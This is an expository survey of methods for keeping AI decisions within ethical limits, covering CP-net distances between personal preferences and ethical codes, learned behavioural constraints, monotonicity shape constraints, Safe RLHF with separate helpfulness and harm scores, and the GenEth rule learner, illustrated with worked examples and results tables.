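*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) starts from the view that a good decision should both be ethical and suit the person who makes it. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe a four-step procedure for this.

1. Write the person's preferences and the ethical code as two CP-nets.
2. Measure the distance between the networks.
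3. If the distance is below a first threshold, follow the person's preferences.
4. Otherwise, go down the person's ordering from the top until you reach an outcome that is an acceptable compromise with the code. A second threshold sets how far from the code it may be.

Suppose a cooking app has learned from Kate's past dinners that she likes peanut sauce, red wine and cake, and that none of these preferences depends on another. Tonight her guest has a severe nut allergy. The app's ethical code ranks dinners without nuts above dinners with nuts. An ordinary CP-net needs a preference for every feature, so whoever writes the code must also rank the wines and desserts. They copy Kate's tastes for these, so her CP-net and the code's differ only about nuts.

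If this difference exceeds the first threshold, the app looks for a compromise. A simple measure of a dinner's distance from the code is the number of features in which it differs from the code's top-ranked dinner. With a second threshold of zero, Kate gets red wine and cake without nuts, which is one step below her favourite. Her network leaves some pairs of dinners unranked, so the app also needs a rule for which of them to try first.

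### Counting the disagreements

The Kendall distance counts the pairs that two complete rankings order differently. A CP-net may leave some pairs unranked, so *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty, p, for each pair that only one of the two networks ranks.

| Pair of outcomes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both networks rank it the same way, or neither ranks it | 0 |
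| Only one network ranks it | p |
| The networks rank it in opposite ways | 1 |

The distance is the total penalty divided by the number of pairs that at least one network ranks, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

The penalty p must be at least 0.5 and less than 1. Suppose one person prefers A to B, a second prefers B to A, and a third has no view. The first two are 1 apart, and each is p from the third. If p were 0.4, the route through the third person would total 0.8, but a detour can't be shorter than the direct distance. Keeping p below 1 means that having no view counts as a smaller difference than disagreeing.

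Kate can choose among eight dinners, which form 28 pairs. Her network and the code agree on 10 pairs and disagree on the 4 that differ only in nuts. Another 10 pairs are ranked in only one network. For example, Kate's network ranks peanut sauce with red wine above no nuts with white wine, but the code leaves them unranked because each is better in one respect. Neither network ranks the last 4 pairs. With p = 0.5, the distance is (4 + 10 × 0.5)/24 = 0.375.

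This ideal distance takes too long to compute for larger networks. Nine yes-or-no features give 512 outcomes and 130,816 pairs, and even a single pair can be hard to compare. Loreggia and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide even whether the distance is zero for CP-nets in general. They left open whether the problem is as hard for networks that have no loops and share a common order of features.

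### Two fast approximations

Both approximations work from the preference tables without listing the outcomes. The first step is to give the tables the same shape. If the choice of wine depends on the dish in only one network, the other network's wine row is written twice, once for meat and once for fish. Every row that differs between the networks then adds a weight to the distance.

The first approximation, O-CPD, needs an order of the features in which no feature depends on a later one in either network. It turns each network into a complete ranking by sorting the outcomes lexicographically in that order. O-CPD is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. For m yes-or-no features,

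O-CPD = (sum of 2^(f + m − 1 − k) over the rows that differ) / (2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1)),

where f is the number of features that come after the row's feature and k is the number of its parents. The denominator is the total number of pairs. The weight is the number of pairs that a row decides, meaning pairs that match on all earlier features and differ on this one. If nuts come first of three features, nothing comes before them and the remaining features can take four combinations in each dinner, so the nut row decides 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. If nuts come last, the row decides only the 4 pairs that match on everything else.

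The second approximation, I-CPD, needs no common order:

I-CPD = (sum of 2^(m − 1 − k + s) over the rows that differ) / (the same sum over all rows),

where s is the number of features that depend directly on the row's feature. Without s, the weight would be the number of pairs that differ only in this feature and to which the row applies. Doubling it for each dependent feature allows for some of the indirect effects. (The published formula sums the denominator over features instead of rows, which can give distances above 1 when features have parents.)

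The table shows Kate's distance from the code, first with three features and then with ten independent features. In both cases, she disagrees with the code only about nuts.

| Measure | Three features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| O-CPD, nuts first | 16/28 = 0.57 | 0.50 |
| O-CPD, nuts last | 4/28 = 0.14 | 0.001 |
| I-CPD, any order | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Ideal distance with p = 0.5, any order | 9/24 = 0.375 | 0.25 |

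Only unranked pairs make the approximations inaccurate. Ivan's network for dish and wine ranks all six pairs of meals, and if someone shares his views on wine but prefers fish to meat, all three measures give 4/6. All three also agree when two networks are identical or exactly opposite.

O-CPD is also useful for group decisions. Suppose a group chooses a meal by majority vote, first on the dish and then on the wine. Loreggia and colleagues proved that the winner is the meal the group would choose if its members changed their networks as little as possible, measured by O-CPD, until they all had the same one. This supports voting on one feature at a time, but if an ethical code is counted as one more voter, the majority can still outvote it.

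### When one of the features is harm

Leo uses the same app and code. He likes nut-free dinners with red wine and fruit for dessert, so he departs from the code only on dessert. The code includes dessert only because every feature needs a row. Leo is exactly as far from the code as Kate by both I-CPD and the ideal distance, although his preference is harmless and hers could kill the guest.

No pair of thresholds can separate the two people. If the first threshold is higher than their distance from the code, both get their favourite dinners. If it is lower, the app compares each person's favourite with the dinner the code ranks best. Each favourite differs from that dinner in one feature, so a second threshold of one allows both the fruit and the peanut sauce, and a threshold of zero rules out both.

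Adding more matters of taste makes this worse. With ten features, I-CPD puts Kate only 0.10 from the code, so she would pass a first threshold of 0.15. The procedure would then choose her favourite dinner without checking it against the code.

O-CPD can distinguish Kate from Leo if the designers put nuts first and dessert last. With three features, Kate is then 0.57 from the code and Leo 0.14, and a first threshold of 0.3 stops only Kate. But the designers can't always put the feature that involves harm first, because a feature must come after its parents. Peanut sauce is dangerous only if the guest is allergic, so a fuller code would have four features in the order allergy, nuts, wine, dessert. If Kate disagrees with it only about serving nuts to allergic guests, her distance falls to 16/120, or 0.13, the same as for a disagreement about which wine to serve.

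Her distance falls because it now also covers dinners for guests without allergies. The designers could avoid this by fixing the facts of the evening first and comparing only the dinners that are still possible. A more reliable solution is to leave serious harm out of the measurement and forbid it, as Greene and colleagues proposed for basic ethical laws. The distance would then cover only questions where compromise is acceptable, such as how much weight a host should give a guest's dislike of cake.

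Rossi and Mattei leave open who should decide which questions those are, and how that decision should vary between cultures and over time. They also ask how to measure distance when the code consists of written rules but the preferences come from a trained model, such as a neural network, that has no table of rows to compare.

### Tests on random networks

Loreggia and colleagues lacked data from real people, so they tested the measures on randomly generated networks, 1,000 for each size from two to nine features. With nine features, computing the ideal distance between two networks took about 33 seconds on average, while each approximation took about 27 milliseconds.

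To test accuracy, the researchers took three networks at a time and asked which of two was closer to the third. O-CPD gave a different answer from the ideal distance in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%, and these rates stayed fairly stable as the networks grew. Simpler measures that compare the rows without weighting them did clearly worse. The researchers also put the average error at no more than 10% of the true distance, but their formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, so typical errors may be larger.

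In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the ideal distance. Like Tesauro's backgammon program, CPMetric has two matching halves. Each half converts one CP-net into a list of numbers, and further layers predict the distance from the two lists. For each size of CP-net, the researchers trained CPMetric on the true distances between about 900 random CP-nets and tested it on pairs from another 100. The smallest size has only 488 possible CP-nets, so its sets were smaller. The table gives the average absolute error for one version of CPMetric, so here overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out.

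| Features | Error, I-CPD | Error, CPMetric | Time, I-CPD | Time, CPMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.69 ms | 0.09 ms |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 1.85 ms | 0.10 ms |
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 4.65 ms | 0.14 ms |

CPMetric was faster and more accurate. The times don't include training, which requires the slow exact calculation for hundreds of thousands of pairs. The researchers hoped that a model trained on small networks would help with larger ones, but left this for later work.

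The experiments used random networks rather than real people's preferences, which limits what the results show about ethical codes. Two random networks agree on some rows and disagree on others by chance, so most of the distances fell in the middle of the range. A code and the people who live by it probably agree on most things, so most real distances would be near zero. The experiments included few pairs that close, yet a designer would set the first threshold in that part of the range. If the threshold were 0.1, an error of 0.04 could easily change whether the app follows Kate's wishes.

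The researchers also report that following the ethical code didn't make decisions significantly worse by the person's own standards. Kate, for example, ends up with an option one step lower in her ordering. But an experiment that counts such steps can't measure how much a real user would mind.

### Duties that arise when someone breaks a rule

Some duties arise only when someone has broken a rule, such as the duty to pay compensation after breaking a contract. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. They are hard to express in standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation), which treats an act as obligatory if it happens in every ideal world. In an ideal world nobody breaks contracts, so nobody pays compensation for breaking one.

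Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022), in *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, use the example of a town that forbids dogs. Anyone who keeps a dog anyway must put up a fence, and anyone without a dog mustn't have one. The ideal town has no dogs and no fences, so the standard logic can't express the dog owner's duty to build a fence. A CP-net can, because it also ranks the situations that fall short of the ideal:

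no dog or fence → fence but no dog → dog with a fence → dog without a fence.

The fence depends on the dog here just as the wine depended on the dish in Ivan's network.

Permissions are harder to represent in ordinary CP-nets. The town's law states that people may have a cat or not, and it doesn't mention bobcats. A generalised CP-net, or GCP-net, can represent both cases because it allows ties and missing rows. A tie between having a cat and not having one records an explicit permission. With no row for bobcats, the network doesn't rank houses with one against houses without one. The missing row shows that the law doesn't settle the disagreement between a resident who assumes he is free to get a bobcat and the mayor, who thinks he should have asked first.

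With GCP-nets, the cooking app's designers also wouldn't have to write rules about wine and dessert. But the 2022 paper notes that nobody had yet defined a distance for GCP-nets, and suggests applying existing measures to the orderings they produce. This works badly for a code that covers only nuts. Leo agrees with such a code completely, but his own network ranks 19 of the 28 pairs of dinners and the code ranks only 4. Each of the other 15 pairs adds 0.5, so his distance is 7.5/19, or 0.39. That is more than Kate's distance from the earlier code, and it comes entirely from Leo's preferences on matters the code doesn't cover.

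Counting only the pairs that the code ranks would put Leo at 0 and Kate at 1. The result depends on which of the two networks is the code, so this measure isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, but a check against a code doesn't need to be symmetrical.

The town example shows another reason to be careful with a single number. Bob has a golden retriever and agrees with the town that a dog needs a fence. A group of activists wants dogs and no fences at all. If Bob shares the town's other views on fences, his O-CPD from the law is 4/6 and the activists' is 5/6. The gap is only 1/6 because the rule that dogs need fences, which protects the neighbours, decides just one of the six pairs.

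A large distance also doesn't show whether the person or the code should change. Loreggia and colleagues suggest that a town could use distances both to find residents whose preferences conflict with the law and to bring the law closer to what residents want. Changing the law this way makes sense for a ban on dogs, which is mostly a matter of local taste, but it would be a poor way to revise a rule that protects a minority.

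Preference networks cannot capture some parts of ethical reasoning. Suppose a doctor ought to visit a patient and, if she visits, ought to bring the test results. Most people would conclude that she ought to bring the results. The network doesn't support this conclusion, because its row about the results applies only if she makes the visit. Rules that offer a choice cause a different problem. If a dog must be either behind a fence or on a leash, whether the owner needs a fence depends on whether she uses a leash, and vice versa. This creates a loop in the network, and neither O-CPD nor I-CPD covers networks with loops.

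### Rules that people think others may break

Following a rule to the letter can also have bad results. Greene and colleagues recall Aristotle's view that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct a law when it gives the wrong result or to fill a gap its drafters didn't foresee. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) studied how ordinary people decide when someone may break the rule against jumping a queue.

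They recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the data from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined one of three queues: at a deli, for a single bathroom or at airport security. The study used 25 reasons for jumping the queue, such as a dropped soup spoon, a forgotten jacket or a flight leaving in 20 minutes. Participants said whether someone with each reason could go ahead without waiting. They also estimated how much better or worse off this would make the queue-jumper and the people waiting, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

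The share of people who approved varied gradually from case to case, whereas a strict rule would have produced a clear "no" every time. At the deli, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar had the most support and a customer who simply wanted a sandwich had the least. The researchers also considered a slightly more complex rule, under which people may go ahead if they don't want the main service that others are queuing for. That rule can't explain the difference in support between the diabetic and the sandwich buyer, since both want to be served food.

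Of all the estimates, the answer to "what if everyone did this?" had the closest link with approval. The question resembles the generalisation test in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, although that test is about whether people's reasons would still hold, not whether they would be worse off. The link doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way, because people who had already decided that the diabetic could go first may then have concluded that it would be fine for every diabetic. Half the participants gave their estimates before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference to the verdicts. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had made the estimates in their heads anyway, but the result would also fit if people reached their verdicts first and based their estimates on them.

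The estimated benefit to the queue-jumper had no clear effect on approval. The estimates also didn't vary clearly with the reason for jumping the queue, even though the reasons ranged from a soda to a medical need. The question about benefit may not have measured what the researchers intended.

To model these judgements, they extended CP-nets into SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variable. Scenario variables describe facts that nobody chooses or ranks, such as the place and the reason. Evaluation variables record the person's estimates of the consequences, and preference variables record the verdict. A verdict can depend directly on the scenario, which represents a quick judgement by rule, or on the estimates, which represents slower thought. In the data, for example, verdicts for the airport differed from those for the deli and the bathroom, but there was no detectable difference between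 the deli and the bathroom.

A short conference version, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), compares how well several models predicted a participant's verdict from the place, the reason and the participant's own estimates.

| Model | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with simple tables | 79% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost (a standard method that combines decision trees) | 79% | 109 ms |
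| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78% | 259 ms |
| Random forest | 77% | 303 ms |
| Single support vector machine | 71% | 6,157 ms |

The best SEP-net matched XGBoost and trained five times faster, but both were fast enough that the difference mattered little. Its main advantage is that people can read its tables. A machine in a real queue would have a harder task than the models did, because it would have to estimate the consequences itself.

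People who write ethical codes could use such data to find exceptions they had overlooked. In the study's preprint, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) describe their work as research into what people think is moral, not what is moral. They also propose extending the distances to SEP-nets so that a designer could notice when an AI system departs from a society's norms. SEP-nets compare outcomes only within the same scenario, so using a distance with the same limit would mean judging Kate's peanut sauce based on tonight's guest, not on all the guests who could safely eat it.

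## Setting ethical limits while the model is being learned

The cooking app learned Kate's preferences first and then compared them with an ethical code. A designer can instead build an ethical limit into the learning process, so that it shapes the system's choices while the system is still learning what people like. The limit can come from examples of acceptable behaviour, or the designer can write it as a mathematical condition that the model must meet.

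### A film recommender with two teachers

Mia is 12, and her father is setting up her account with a film service. He marks some films as suitable and others as unsuitable. After that, the service receives only Mia's ratings. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm for this situation, where nobody states the rule and the parent isn't there to check each recommendation.

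The algorithm builds on the contextual bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each round, the system receives some features of the situation, picks one of several options and gets feedback on how good that option was, but not on how good the others would have been. It therefore has to try options it has little data on. Thompson sampling does this by keeping a range of plausible estimates for each option. In each round, it draws one estimate per option at random and picks the option with the highest draw. An uncertain option has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the option gets tried.

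The film service would apply this in two phases.

1. The system proposes films, and the father says whether each one is allowed. From his answers, the system learns a permission score based on features such as genre.
2. The system recommends films and learns a separate reward score from Mia's ratings. In each round it picks the option with the highest total of w × reward + (1 − w) × permission.

The designer sets the weight w. With w = 1 the system ignores the father, and with w = 0 it ignores Mia's tastes. Suppose a horror film has a reward score of 0.9 and a permission score of 0.1, while a comedy has 0.4 and 0.9. With w = 0.5 the totals are 0.50 and 0.65, so Mia gets the comedy. With w = 0.75 they are 0.70 and 0.53, so she gets the horror film. A strong taste can outweigh the limit unless w is low.

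Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, point out that keeping the two models separate lets different people supply them and lets the designer choose how to combine them. For example, Mia's father can change his mind about thrillers without erasing the service's model of her tastes.

### What the limit cost

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the algorithm on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They took the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and filled in missing ratings with predictions. The data contain no ages or parental limits, so the researchers gave each user a random age band and made up a table of which genres each band could see. They ruled out a film if any of its genres was forbidden for the user's age band.

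The table shows results for 50,000 recommendations, made after the system had trained on 50,000 examples of the limit. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the loss is the difference between the best available reward and the one the system received.

| System | Average loss per recommendation | Forbidden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (tastes only) | 0.182 | 23,390 |
| w = 0.75 | 0.212 | 2,198 |
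| w = 0.5 | 0.224 | 525 |
| w = 0.25 | 0.242 | 349 |
| w = 0 (limit only) | 0.288 | 322 |
| Knows the exact limit and always obeys it | 0.220 | 0 |

Perfect obedience lowered reward by 0.038, from 0.220 to 0.182. With w = 0.5, the learned limit lowered reward by about the same amount and cut violations from 47% of recommendations to 1%.

The 322 violations at w = 0 occurred because the system had learned the limit imperfectly. This version also used Thompson sampling in the first phase, which favours options that already seem allowed and so probably left the system with too few examples of forbidden ones. When the system made random proposals instead, 50,000 examples reduced the violations at w = 0 to one, and 100,000 eliminated them.

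With 100,000 random examples and w = 0.25, the system broke no limits and lost slightly less reward than the system given the exact limit (0.222 against 0.229). This difference is probably noise, because the second system's loss varied between 0.207 and 0.229 across sets of runs even though it didn't need the training examples.

The experiment may also understate how much a child loses under the limit. In each round, the system received a film and chose which of the 100 users to recommend it to, so it could obey the limit by offering a horror film to an adult. A real service has to find another film for Mia, and if she likes mostly forbidden genres, she will lose more than the average suggests.

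In a second test, the system chose doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from 39 facts about each patient. The researchers invented two extra traits and forbade the drug for patients who had both. The system earned reward only for prescribing the correct dose, so obeying the rule always reduced its reward. With w = 0.25, it did about as well as a system that knew the rule, but it still made about 75 errors per 1,000 decisions. Parents might tolerate an occasional unsuitable film recommendation, but a hospital that can state such a rule should enforce it directly.

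### Learning limits from a series of actions

Some limits are worth breaking in an emergency, such as the speed limit on the way to hospital. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) treats such limits as soft constraints on an agent that makes a series of decisions. Each violation carries a penalty, and the agent weighs the penalties against its goal.

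The test world is a grid of 81 squares. The agent loses 4 points for a straight move and about 5.7 for a diagonal one, and it gains 10 for reaching the goal. Some squares, moves and colours carry a penalty of 50. One move in ten fails, and the agent makes a random move instead. Going around a single forbidden square means replacing two straight moves with two diagonal ones, which loses only 3.3 more points, far less than the penalty. If the only way around took 13 extra straight moves, the agent would lose 52 more points and would do better to cross the square.

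The learner knows the map, the goal and the cost of moving, but has to infer the penalties from other agents' routes. It assumes that demonstrators choose a route with a probability proportional to exp(total reward), adjusted for failed moves. It then changes the penalty on each feature in proportion to

(how often the current model expects to meet the feature) − (how often the demonstrators met it).

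If the model predicts an average of 0.6 blue squares per trip and the demonstrators averaged only 0.1, the learning algorithm raises the penalty for crossing blue squares. Learning stops when the two averages match.

In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) tested a method that learns penalties from demonstrations. Given 100 demonstrations, it almost never found a penalty where there was none. They also tested whether penalties carry over to new maps. Across 50 random grids, agents that started with penalties from an earlier grid learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started from scratch.

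The 2022 paper counts false alarms but not missed constraints. If no sensible route goes near a forbidden corner, the demonstrations contain no evidence about it, so it would be unfair to count the miss against the algorithm. But the miss still matters to someone who relies on the agent, because the agent's next goal might be in that corner.

### Combining the limit with the goal

After learning the penalties, the agent has two policies, one based only on the goal and one based on both the goal and the limits. Glazier and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. The greedy method takes whichever action has the highest value under either policy. The weighted average mixes the two policies' probabilities for each action. The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person attends to one consideration at a time, switches between them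 at random, and adds up the comparisons between options until it is time to choose.

The psychological model can represent compromises that averaging the two policies cannot. Suppose the goal policy gives a cautious move a probability of 1/6, a middling move 1/3 and a direct move 1/2, and the limit policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average gives the middling move a probability of 1/3, so the cautious or the direct move is always at least as likely. People often favour the middling move, and it is also the most likely move under the psychological model if attention is on the goal 55% of the time.

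In 100 random grids, with limits learned from 200 demonstrations each, the psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average at every weighting. It also broke fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties. Part of this advantage probably comes from its more decisive choices. Taking a weighted average of probabilities is like tossing a biased coin before every step to decide which policy to follow, so the agent may start a detour and then abandon it.

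The demonstrators were computer programs following the best policy for each grid, so the results don't show that the agent makes trade-offs as people do. The researchers planned to run experiments with people later.

### A limit written as a mathematical condition

Someone who can state a principle precisely may not need examples. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, consider principles of the form "this input must never count against a person". If z is the input and x stands for all the others, the model's score f must satisfy

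f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every δ > 0 and every x and z.

This condition is called monotonicity. Like a row of a CP-net, it applies all else being equal.

The main example uses records of 27,234 American law students. The models used each student's undergraduate grade average (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) score to predict whether the student would pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law. A law school using such a model to choose applicants would presumably not want it to penalise better grades.

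An ordinary neural network still rated some lower scores above higher ones. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated a GPA of 2.7 above one of 3.5, and among students with a GPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Gradient boosted trees, another standard method, made the same kind of mistake. The models had 19,064 training examples, but few students had such low scores, so the models could fit noise in the data. The pattern could also appear in data without noise. For example, if a large, good university gave every student a 2.7, that grade would predict success better than some higher ones.

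Wang and Gupta then trained a generalised additive model with and without the condition. This kind of model fits a curve for each input and adds up the results.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94.97% | 94.89% |
| Gradient boosted trees | 95.04% | 94.80% |
| Additive model, no conditions | 94.93% | 94.89% |
| Additive model, both inputs monotonic | 94.90% | 94.97% |

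The two conditions lowered training accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. In testing, the constrained model was 0.08 points more accurate, a difference of about four students in the test set, which is too few to matter. Accuracy is also a weak test here because nearly 95% of the students in the original study eventually passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would score about as well as any of these models. As in the earlier hiring example, accuracy did not reveal the problem that three of the four models penalised some students for better results.

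Enforcing a principle can lower a model's accuracy. On credit records from 30,000 people in Taiwan, an unconstrained model rated customers who were five or six months behind on a bill as safer than those who were two or three months behind. Requiring that paying earlier never hurt a customer's rating, in any of six months, lowered test accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%. That is about 70 extra errors on the same 6,000 test customers, more than chance would usually produce, although Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance because training accuracy barely changed.

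### Why the condition holds for every input

In the additive model, each curve consists of straight lines between 20 points. The training program keeps each point at least as high as the one before it. If a training step produces heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the program changes them to the nearest sequence that never falls, which is 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.7. None of the curves slopes downwards, so their sum doesn't either, and the condition holds even for combinations of grades and test scores that no student has ever had.

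A learned limit has no such guarantee. Mia's service can only extrapolate to kinds of film her father never marked, and the grid agent has no data on corners that no demonstrator approached. More examples help only if they cover the cases that later come up. But a limit can be learned even if it is hard to state, since the father may be able to recognise an unsuitable film without being able to define one. A badly chosen condition also applies in every case, including those where it does harm.

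### Which principles fit this form

The condition needs an input that has an order and a principle that favours one direction. Wang and Gupta suggest several examples:

| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Pay people no less for doing more of the same work | Pay never falls as hours rise |
| Give sicker patients priority for transplants | Priority never falls as severity rises |
| Don't punish first-time offenders more harshly than repeat offenders | The penalty never falls as past offences rise |
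| Favour poorer schools when other things are equal | The score never falls as the poverty level rises |

The condition forbids a model from penalizing better grades but doesn't require it to reward them, so a model that ignores grades meets it. It also can't express a principle whose direction depends on something else. Extra fluids help a dehydrated patient but may harm one with heart failure, so neither "more is better" nor "less is better" is right as a general rule. The condition can't be applied to photographs, addresses or voices, because they have no order.

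A condition that applies only with "all else being equal" can also fail to protect people when inputs change together. Suppose a hiring model must never penalise experience but may penalise age. An applicant who works another year also gets a year older, so her score can fall even though the model obeys the condition. Wang and Gupta accept that the method is fully effective only if designers identify and constrain every relevant input.

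Fairness between individuals does not ensure fairness between groups. Suppose a college scores applicants 0.8 if they do ten hours of activities a week and 0.2 if they do none, regardless of family income. This model never favours a rich applicant over a poor one with the same hours. But if 75% of rich applicants and 25% of poor ones do the ten hours, the average score is 0.65 for rich applicants and 0.35 for poor ones. Wang and Gupta proved a bound on this gap. The rich group's average can be at most C times the poor group's, where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares at any level of activity. Here C is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

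Other conditions on a model's shape could express more principles. *Global Optimization Networks* (2022) lists diminishing returns, which could limit how much a tenth year on a waiting list adds, and dominance, which could make urgency count for more than waiting time. But *Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) notes that research on building such conditions into neural networks has focused mostly on monotonicity and convexity, and that many other conditions still need work.

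### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Harm is not a labelled input that a chatbot's designers can constrain, so they have to learn what counts as harmful from people's judgements. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected judgements of harm separately from judgements of helpfulness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. Raters who must choose a single better answer have to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different raters will do so differently.

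In Safe RLHF, raters first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall judgement.

The researchers train two models on these data. The reward model scores helpfulness and uses the usual loss for comparisons. The cost model scores harm, but a limit on harm needs a fixed zero point, which comparisons don't provide. The researchers add a term to its loss that uses the safety labels to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. On test data, the cost models correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or unsafe.

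The chatbot then learns to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. Training uses a weight λ that works like a price for harm. The chatbot maximises average reward minus λ times average cost. When the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, and when the chatbot is safely within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Dai and colleagues applied this three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. According to human judges, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

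The researchers compared the self-adjusting λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, though, the right fixed weight can do equally well. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under mild conditions, the best chatbot within the limit is the one that maximises reward − λ × cost, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, for a single value of λ.

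They used this result to avoid retraining the chatbot. Their method samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts and searches for the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit. The search is quick because raising λ never raises the average cost. For each new prompt, best-of-N sampling picks the answer with the highest combined score. For example, if one answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and another has a reward of 2.5 and a cost of −1, the method picks the first, more harmful answer when λ = 0. With λ = 0.6, the value they found for a small Llama model, the scores are 2.2 and 3.1, so it picks the safer answer.

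On 1,024 test prompts, this method had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of those that leave the chatbot unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ made little difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. Both ratings seem to have largely reflected general quality, so such a judge isn't much use for measuring the trade-off between them.

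### From an average to a guarantee

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead because standard training methods can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. A chatbot can meet this limit and still give a seriously harmful answer. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within the limit.

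Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that a chatbot may meet the limit in training only by luck. They set aside some prompts and accept the trained model only if

mean cost + t × (standard deviation / √m) ≤ 0,

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on the required confidence. Suppose the mean is −0.10, the standard deviation is 2 and the developer wants 95% confidence. With 1,000 answers the left side is just above zero, so the procedure returns "No Solution Found". With 4,000 it is −0.05, and the model passes. To improve the odds of passing, the method also trains against a stricter limit than the one it tests.

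The guarantee applies to average cost as the cost model measures it, so it doesn't cover harms that the model misses. It also holds only for prompts like those in the test. The 2025 method drops the extra loss term that fixed the zero point, so developers have to determine themselves which costs correspond to harmful answers.

Other successors change the limit itself. Chittepu and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs, so that many mild answers can't make up for a few terrible ones. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) puts a condition on each training example, although meeting it in training doesn't ensure that every new answer will comply. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the self-adjusting weight with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the separation of reward and cost to models that take images, and *SafeDojo* (2026) extends it to robot control. A robot's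 designers can often define harm in physical terms, such as a collision, while a chatbot's developers depend on raters and the list of harms those raters use.

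## Extracting written principles from learned judgements

The raters for Safe RLHF worked from a written list of harms, but most preference data record only choices, with no rule or reason given. Several researchers have tried to work backwards from such judgements to principles in ordinary language, which a developer could then compare with those it has published. Fossemò and colleagues' rules about recipes described features fixed in advance, such as meat and dairy. Moral verdicts and chatbot answers have no agreed list of features, so those studying them also had to find suitable terms for stating the principles.

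### GenEth: a rule learned from ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that prompts ethicists for judgements about particular cases and learns from them a rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. In the main example, the rule determines whether a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something.

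Each action gets a whole number for every duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. Taking control scores −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, +1 for keeping to the speed limit and −1 for preventing harm to people. Leaving the driver alone gets the opposite scores. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the program subtracts the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver alone and stores the differences: +2, −2 and +2.

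The learned rule has the form

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ₖ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙₖ),

where Δdᵢ is how much better the action does on duty i than its alternative, and each v is a lower bound. The program starts with bounds so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. It raises them until the rule gets no verdict backwards, and adds another "or" whenever a correct verdict would otherwise drop out. After six cases, an action was preferable if at least one of these statements was true:

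1. It does at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
2. It does at least 1 point better at preventing a collision.
3. It does at least 1 point better at preventing harm to people.
4. It does at least 1 point better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
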